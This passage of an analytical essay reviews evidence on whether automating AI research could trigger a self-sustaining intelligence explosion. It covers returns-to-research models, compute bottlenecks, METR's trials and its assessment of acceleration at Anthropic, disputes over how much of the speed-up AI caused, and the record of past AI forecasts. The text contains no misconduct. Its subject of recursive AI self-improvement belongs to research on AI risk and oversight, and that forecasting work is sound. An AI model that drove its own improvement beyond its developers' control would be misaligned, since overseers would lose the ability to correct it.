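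From these estimates, Chan and colleagues derive how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They average the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With effort proportional to efficiency, the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λ − β) = A^0.39

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. A tenfold pace requires log₂ 10/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take

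4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is sound, but the 17 months depends heavily on r. With β unchanged and r at 1.2 instead of about 1.4, reaching a tenfold pace takes 31 months. The λ value of 1.40 is also suspicious. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which may mean that growing compute has inflated the estimate. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r at about 1.4 gives 23 months.

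There also have to be enough efficiency gains left to discover. Eight and a half doublings are a 360-fold gain in efficiency, and at r = 1.2 the gain would have to be nearly 90,000-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so a 360-fold gain is not absurd. But the earlier gain came while compute was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues assume that compute stays fixed.

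### Can AI researchers do without more experiments?

A company with a million AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. How much this limits them depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. A fixed supply of chips needn't stop them if they can choose their tests more carefully and learn more from small ones, but if every promising idea needs a large test, most of them will be waiting for computing time.

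In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for another when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, plentiful AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing.

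They got opposite answers from two versions of the model:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Researchers can easily replace compute |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10, which is effectively zero | Researchers can't replace experiments at all |

The disagreement comes from which price is compared with salaries. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if it could replace researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to salaries. Companies kept paying for such experiments, as they would if hiring more researchers could not replace them.

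The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments in advance, which is central to the second version of the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much research compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The two figures may define experiments differently, but a gap that large shows that outsiders know little about this ratio.

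The result that supports an explosion is also unstable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Allowing for the size of the largest models changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if computing power of any kind were the right input. The version with large experiments is probably closer to how AI research works, even though the data for it are worse.

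A compute bottleneck would still leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would still fit two and a half years of progress into a month. Davidson later accepted a commenter's point that this simple model fits history badly, because the ratio of researchers to compute has changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. He thought this was a weaker objection to a model based on near-full-size experiments.

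Efficiency gains may not relieve a shortage of chips for experiments. They reduce the compute needed for any given experiment, but they also let a company train a better leading model with the same chips, and testing ideas for that model may still take as many chips as before. Getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments is a more promising solution. Researchers already do this with scaling laws, but nobody knows how much AI could improve the predictions.

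Improvements that only work at large scale cause a related problem. If most new methods are like that, efficiency gains would dwindle once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have found such methods because their compute was growing and they had little reason to look for methods that work with less. A company with a fixed supply of chips would look for different methods. That's plausible, but it also means that past efficiency growth is a poor guide to what the company would find.

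### People, data and time

Tasks that AI can't do would limit progress even if chips were plentiful. If people have to do a tenth of the work on every project and AI does the rest instantly, projects get at most ten times faster. The usual reply is that people's share will shrink as AI improves, but the speedup then depends on how quickly it shrinks.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worked out how quickly that would have to happen. In his model, an explosion requires AI to get cheaper to run fast enough to expand the AI workforce, and to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold back progress. He expresses each requirement as a return to research that, like r, must exceed 1.

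To estimate how fast AI takes over tasks, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do all research tasks shorter than its time horizon. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On this basis, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do, so about 1% would be left after five doublings. He estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations.

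Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He also leaves out the need for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. The 3.45 is probably too high as well, because METR chose its tasks for a test, and results on them may not carry over to work such as deciding which project to pursue. The more useful finding is that uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Changing the same input also reversed the conclusion in the calibration above. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the loop sustains itself now, whereas Tadepalli calculates whether it eventually would if recent trends continued.

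Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Companies have partly avoided this limit through reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. A computer can quickly check much of the work in AI research, but in biology a single lab test may take weeks. A data shortage is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it everywhere.

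Training also takes time, which can be three months or more for a leading model. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" that ignores this kind of delay. If AI designers take two years to double the speed of computers, they can then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord (2026) proved in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth like this can reach infinity only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If a round can't take less than a month, speed never becomes infinite, but it would still double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord's result is therefore a good objection to the claim that speed would become infinite, but a weak objection to the claim that AI could make years of progress in months.

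Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a limit on how fast gains can grow in slower self-improvement loops. Suppose each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large in the next generation of AI, and each generation takes six months. Unless the company shortens that cycle, an initial gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers work on it.

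Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that efficiency gains could progressively shorten experiments and training runs, because a model that needs half the compute can finish in half the time. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues think both methods could help, but found no direct evidence of how much.

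In Burtsev's model, fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company that hires twice as many researchers will progress faster even if each AI system does little to improve the next. But a loop that has just crossed the threshold grows so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Ord adds that a measurement above 1 today doesn't guarantee an explosion, because returns can fall later, and that a measurement below 1 doesn't rule one out.

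### What exactly would accelerate?

The discussion so far has treated AI ability as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues split it into narrow ability, which helps with improving AI, and broad ability, which matters for the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow ability, so narrow ability could accelerate while broad ability kept improving at its old pace. They think this is more likely in the near term, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster but not whether a business plan is good.

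Even the narrow loop could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient cuts total compute by just under half, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Some processes also have hard limits. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. If the loop stalled for these reasons, progress would speed up only temporarily, but the speedup could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

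There is some evidence of such a pattern. METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT and compared them with people doing the same work. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The comparison covered one task and used a single run, and better agents may already get further. But the result is consistent with agents being good at collecting easy gains and worse at finding new approaches.

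Measures of narrow ability could rise without limit while other important abilities lag. Ord points out that a system that never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be slow to learn from new experience or poor at original work. In that case, explosive growth in the time horizon would lead to very reliable software engineering instead of superintelligence.

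People who expect a broad acceleration can reasonably reply that AI that is good only at checkable research might still discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with biology and business as well as programming. But estimates of r can't show how likely such a discovery is, because they measure how quickly researchers find efficiency gains, not how far those gains carry over to work that a computer can't check.

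## Has AI already accelerated AI research?

A feedback loop in AI research has to start with AI making researchers more productive. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence on whether this is happening. It points to a real speed-up at Anthropic, the company outsiders have studied most closely, but is much weaker on how much of that speed-up comes from AI.

AI could help a programmer finish a task sooner, help a researcher get more done in a month, or help a company's models improve faster. The gain is usually largest for the programmer's task and smallest for the models, because coding is only part of research and researchers have to wait for chips to test new ideas.

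The table lists the available evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether AI changes how long a task takes | Whether a company's models improve faster |
| Growth in capability scores | Whether models improve faster | Why they do |
| Discoveries outside AI companies | Whether people find more than they used to | Whether AI research has sped up too |
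| Output counts | How much more staff produce | How much of it is useful |
| Staff surveys | What staff believe | Whether they are right |

Trials come first because random assignment rules out other causes. But a good trial can't replace capability scores, because the scores are closer to what forecasters want to know.

Outside discoveries have the advantage that anyone can count them. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such counts can also rise because more people are looking. Finding a flaw in a program is also different from training a model. New algorithms are the most relevant of these discoveries because better algorithms are an input to AI.

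### Why the trials stopped working

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generation, so the slowdown is poor evidence about today's tools, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and METR's measurements is still a good reason to be wary of surveys.

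METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who signed up.

Refusals like these can hide a large speed-up. Suppose AI makes five developers twice as fast and another five only 10% faster, for an average speed-up of 1.55 times. If four of the five who gain most refuse to take part, the average among the remaining six is 1.25 times. The trial would correctly measure the speed-up for its participants but understate it for developers in general.

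Some of the remaining developers ran several AI agents at once, which made their time on each task hard to measure. Someone who supervises three agents on three tasks for an hour has spent either an hour or 20 minutes on each, depending on how we count. Becker and colleagues concluded that the data were unreliable evidence of AI's current effect, and began redesigning the study.

The refusals show that developers value AI highly, but not how much faster it makes them, since the developers in the first trial also thought it was helping.

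### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff reported a median uplift of fourfold, but it wasn't clear what "fourfold" meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. AI must be as useful to the company as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without any AI. The extra hours would go to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. But an employee who produces four times as much code could honestly answer "four" even if the uplift didn't meet this definition.

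By October the reported figure had risen to about twelvefold, based on informal polls on the company's Slack in which staff voted with emoji. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff did the same, a reported uplift of 4 would actually be about 2.8. Nobody knows whether the error carries over to different people and much better tools, so this only roughly indicates how far off the answers might be.

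### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its staff were each adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what it implies for uplift. He starts with a standard economic formula in which research output Y depends on code, q_n, and everything else a researcher produces, q_o:

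Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, uplift is

U = M^β

Kwa sets β at one half, so eight times the code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

The formula assumes that code is a moderately good substitute for other work. Kwa also tries other values of σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. At σ = 3, code is a good substitute, so researchers spend 95% of their time on it. To produce eight times as much code, they need AI to make each hour of coding only 4.2 times as productive, and uplift is 3.07. At σ = 0.5, code is of little use without other work, and researchers spend only 17% of their time on it. AI must then make each hour of coding 23 times as productive to produce the same increase in code. This frees a lot of time for other work, and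 uplift is 2.75.

The answers are so similar partly by coincidence. Near σ = 1, changing σ changes the logarithm of uplift by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M = 2, which means M = e², or about 7.4. Eight is very close to that.

The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa set β at roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The result also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The table applies his simple formula to both figures.

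| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift if code output rose 8-fold | Uplift if it really rose 4.4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| One half | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Two thirds | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Correcting for longer code also takes M away from e², so σ matters more than it did.

Kwa considers other ways the estimate could be too high. AI may help most with the least important code, and allowing for this lowers his range to between 2.3 and 2.7. Staff may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for visualising a project's tasks, or code more because it has become more fun. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. An uplift above 2 is plausible on this evidence, but lines of code alone can't establish it.

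Even an uplift of 2.83 wouldn't double the pace of AI progress, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling its overall pace.

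### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. Anthropic provided free AI use for the work but did not pay METR.

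For the pace of progress, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. It compared growth in the scores since October 2025 with growth in the preceding period, starting in March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results, and Brinsa's account agrees on the first three:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
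|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They based this judgement partly on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish.

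The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out METR's choices about which models to include and what to assume about task difficulty. The index has no natural unit, so an assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 deserves more weight than the interval.

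METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

A single exceptional model can also make a trend look steeper. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might just be larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could later return to a slower pace. The unreleased models are evidence against such a slowdown, because they came later and continued the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI system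 redraw METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would still be a substantial acceleration.

### Was AI the cause?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the same 80% estimate and calls it tentative.

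The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try far more of them. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, though the report shows that explanation wasn't AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although staff saw early signs of this.

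Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

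This explanation fits the fact that each company's trend has steepened once, by about the same amount. It might also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, since OpenAI's progress had already sped up during the earlier period. But METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't tell how good its reasons were, but they can look for a second speed-up at OpenAI, whose researchers also use capable agents. If none appears, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more likely.

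The public evidence therefore supports a speed-up more strongly than it supports the 80% figure. METR's guess deserves some weight because its staff saw data that others haven't, but a forecaster should allow for a much smaller contribution from AI.

### Does twice the progress mean ten times the uplift?

The day after METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR but did not work on this assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

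If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to provide all the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose compute had been growing fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, so effective compute grew 40-fold a year. Doubling that pace means growing 1,600-fold (40²) a year. Compute still provides a factor of 4, so efficiency has to provide a factor of 400. The growth rate of efficiency must rise by a factor of ln 400/ln 10, or about 2.6. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

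Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that efficiency improves at a rate proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, making efficiency improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that this brings the required uplift to about 10, and notes that this figure is close to the 12 Anthropic's staff reported.

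Agreement with the staff polls adds little support, because the polls are weak evidence. A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with the code figures. If AI helped only with coding, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, Kwa's formula would require 100 times as much code. Anthropic reported eight times as much in the second quarter. AI has improved since then and also helps with other work, but there is still a large gap to explain.

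Cotra then gives a "naive extrapolation" in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence arrives within a year. METR's data don't yet show such compounding. A one-off boost would produce a single change to a steeper straight line, whereas compounding would make the line keep getting steeper. dprkay suspects the line has kept getting steeper, with a pace of about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and 2 times more recently, but the error bars are too wide to tell. Rising uplift wouldn't settle whether the acceleration is compounding either, because by Cotra's reasoning uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at twice the old pace.

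### How much credit should compute get?

The weakest assumption in Cotra's argument is that compute for experiments followed its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute. If AI doubles the number of ideas each researcher can try, the company can productively use twice as many chips to test them.

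In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, because 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from AI's help and 45% from the extra compute. If METR's 80% is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, since training compute and research compute can grow at different rates. But Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives, not from measurements, that research compute grew faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, found that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That total includes the cost of serving customers, and it doesn't show whether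 the research part began to grow faster. The argument needs faster growth, since steady growth would only have supported the old pace.

Buying or reassigning chips may also have become more expensive, so Anthropic may have added less research compute than the simple model predicts. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports his reply that for AI to account for the full 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the amount doubled.

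METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, we could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. But to predict what happens when the supply of chips stops growing, we have to separate the effect of AI's help from the effect of the extra compute. In the example above, AI's help without the extra compute speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, instead of 2.

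Other estimates depend heavily on the answer. If labour and research compute rose together, making efficiency improve 2.6 times as fast would initially take an uplift of 2.6. If compute stayed on its old path, it would take 2.6², or about 6.8. The 2.6 figure is close to Kwa's estimate, but it leaves out the extra help needed as ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project's new dates also depend on the answer. Its figure of 1.7 for the speed-up from AI alone is about 2^0.8, and replacing METR's 80% with Tadepalli's 44% gives 2^0.44, or about 1.4.

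### The sceptical case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His main reasons are that progress gets harder over time and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain it. If he is measuring the same thing as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate corresponds to a product of about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Their central calibration gave 0.59.

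Writing in September, before METR's report, Naam also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's results weaken the case that nothing has changed, at least at Anthropic. They don't refute his main claim, because AI could double the pace of progress once and the feedback loop could still fade without more chips and staff. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the debate needs better data.

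His argument and Tadepalli's partly support each other, because the more of the speed-up that came from extra research compute, the weaker the loop must be without it. Cotra's tenfold uplift would suggest a stronger loop only if modest improvements in AI produced it. If it took very large improvements, the loop could still be weak.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, but readers still can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

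METR's report is better evidence than a company's statement about itself, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose where redactions affected them. But METR had reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving capabilities.

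In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

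Anthropic's stock-market listing in November gives outsiders another reason for caution. Tom's Hardware noted that the company published its unaudited June figures on code and AI performance days after filing to go public. Faster research appeals to investors, but reporting a dramatic acceleration also invites regulation, and misleading investors risks lawsuits. We therefore can't assume that the figures err in a particular direction.

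### What would settle the argument?

The explanations for Anthropic's speed-up can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers faster | Teams that get a better model first make faster progress | Results from giving teams the model at different times |
| More compute for experiments | Progress rises and falls with research compute | Monthly research compute, separate from final training runs |
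| Reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic | OpenAI shows no second speed-up | Scores for each company's models, with compute for reinforcement learning |
| More or better staff | Progress speeds up after hiring | Research headcount by month and area |
| Models fit the benchmarks better | Gains are smaller on new tests | Scores on tests that outsiders write after training ends |

To use Cunningham and colleagues' model, outsiders need a breakdown of research spending, the growth rate of each part, and measurements of efficiency over the same period. To improve on Kwa's estimate, they would need to know how researchers' time has shifted between coding and other work, and what a sample of the new code does. Companies could publish much of this information without revealing how their methods work.

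Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some useful disclosures, including measures of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. It also says Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations regular access to its internal systems and data. Figures on compute would help most with Tadepalli's question if they covered the months before October 2025, because figures from a single date can't show whether growth sped up.

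Records alone may not separate the causes of faster research, since better AI, more chips and more staff tend to arrive together. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, called for experiments to test the assumptions in this debate. For example, a company could give randomly chosen research teams twice their usual compute for three months and measure how much further they get towards an agreed goal. This would help show how well researchers can substitute for compute.

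The same approach could test the effect of AI without asking anyone to work without it. The company could give a new internal model to half of its teams, again chosen at random, six weeks before the others. The other teams would keep the previous model, so they would have less reason to refuse than the participants in METR's trial. Evaluators who don't know which teams had the new model could judge the results. The experiment would measure the benefit of one new model rather than of AI as a whole, but the feedback loop depends on that benefit. Six weeks might be too short to see any effect on a finished model, so the teams would need smaller goals, such as reducing the compute that a standard training run requires.

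## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Outsiders can judge AI forecasts by their track record. People have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive for more than sixty years, and a few people have gone back to check them.

### Twenty years away, whatever the year

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Armstrong and Sotala looked for signs of knowledge in the predictions, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future and they couldn't count how many had come true. If experts can foresee AI, they should roughly agree with one another, and their dates should differ from those of amateurs. The experts disagreed widely, and their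 dates looked much like everyone else's. The most common prediction, regardless of when it was made, was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later.

The collection of predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed overrepresents people who expected AI soon. AI Impacts reanalysed it and found that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. In a survey from the early 1970s, most of the computer scientists surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted that survey as a single prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions from before 1980. The belief that early researchers all expected AI soon therefore comes largely from the few who said so in public.

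In later surveys of AI researchers, the median date moved from 2061 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this was a response to progress or the old habit of predicting AI 15 to 25 years away. The habit alone can't explain the change, because the first of those surveys, in 2016, gave a median date 45 years away, and people who always answer "in 20 years" give later dates as time passes.

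### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for both 2009 and 2019, so we can compare one person's accuracy at ten and twenty years. Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade both sets. They found the 2009 predictions about evenly split between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for ten years. For 2019, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 predictions and rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong (Armstrong, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, 2020).

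Kurzweil graded the predictions for 2009 much more generously, counting 127 of 147 (86%) as correct or essentially correct in a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Armstrong's first estimate of the success rate was above 50%, but a reader who required every part of a prediction to be right suggested 10 to 20%.

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's record is about what he predicted rather than what happened. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's report on the 2009 predictions, noted that a prediction like "people talk to their computers" could mean that everyone does it, most people do, or somebody has done it at least once. The graders also divided the text differently. A sentence with three claims, two of them right, scores two out of three if the grader splits it and zero out of one if not. Any single percentage for Kurzweil is therefore nearly meaningless, but the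 drop in accuracy from his predictions for 2009 to those for 2019 is more informative, because Armstrong used similar methods for both.

### The forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and asked for numerical forecasts to avoid this problem. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

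| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their pessimism didn't extend to technology in general. The median forecasts of the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

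Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't clearly beat the algorithm. This is encouraging for trend-based forecasting, though the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, for which extending the trend is bound to work well.

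Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then, most of all in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the institute's newer panel, LEAP, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and says that Todd's own forecast had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

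LEAP's forecasts of time horizons suggest that forecasters erred partly because they expected slower growth than the recent trend. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's original doubling time. At the recent pace of one doubling about every four months, the forecast would have been more than six hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

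The same experts' median forecast was that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Together, their median answers imply that the horizon would double once in the rest of 2026 and then barely once more in the next three or four years. The two medians may come from different people, but many panelists seem not to have worked out what a growth rate implied.

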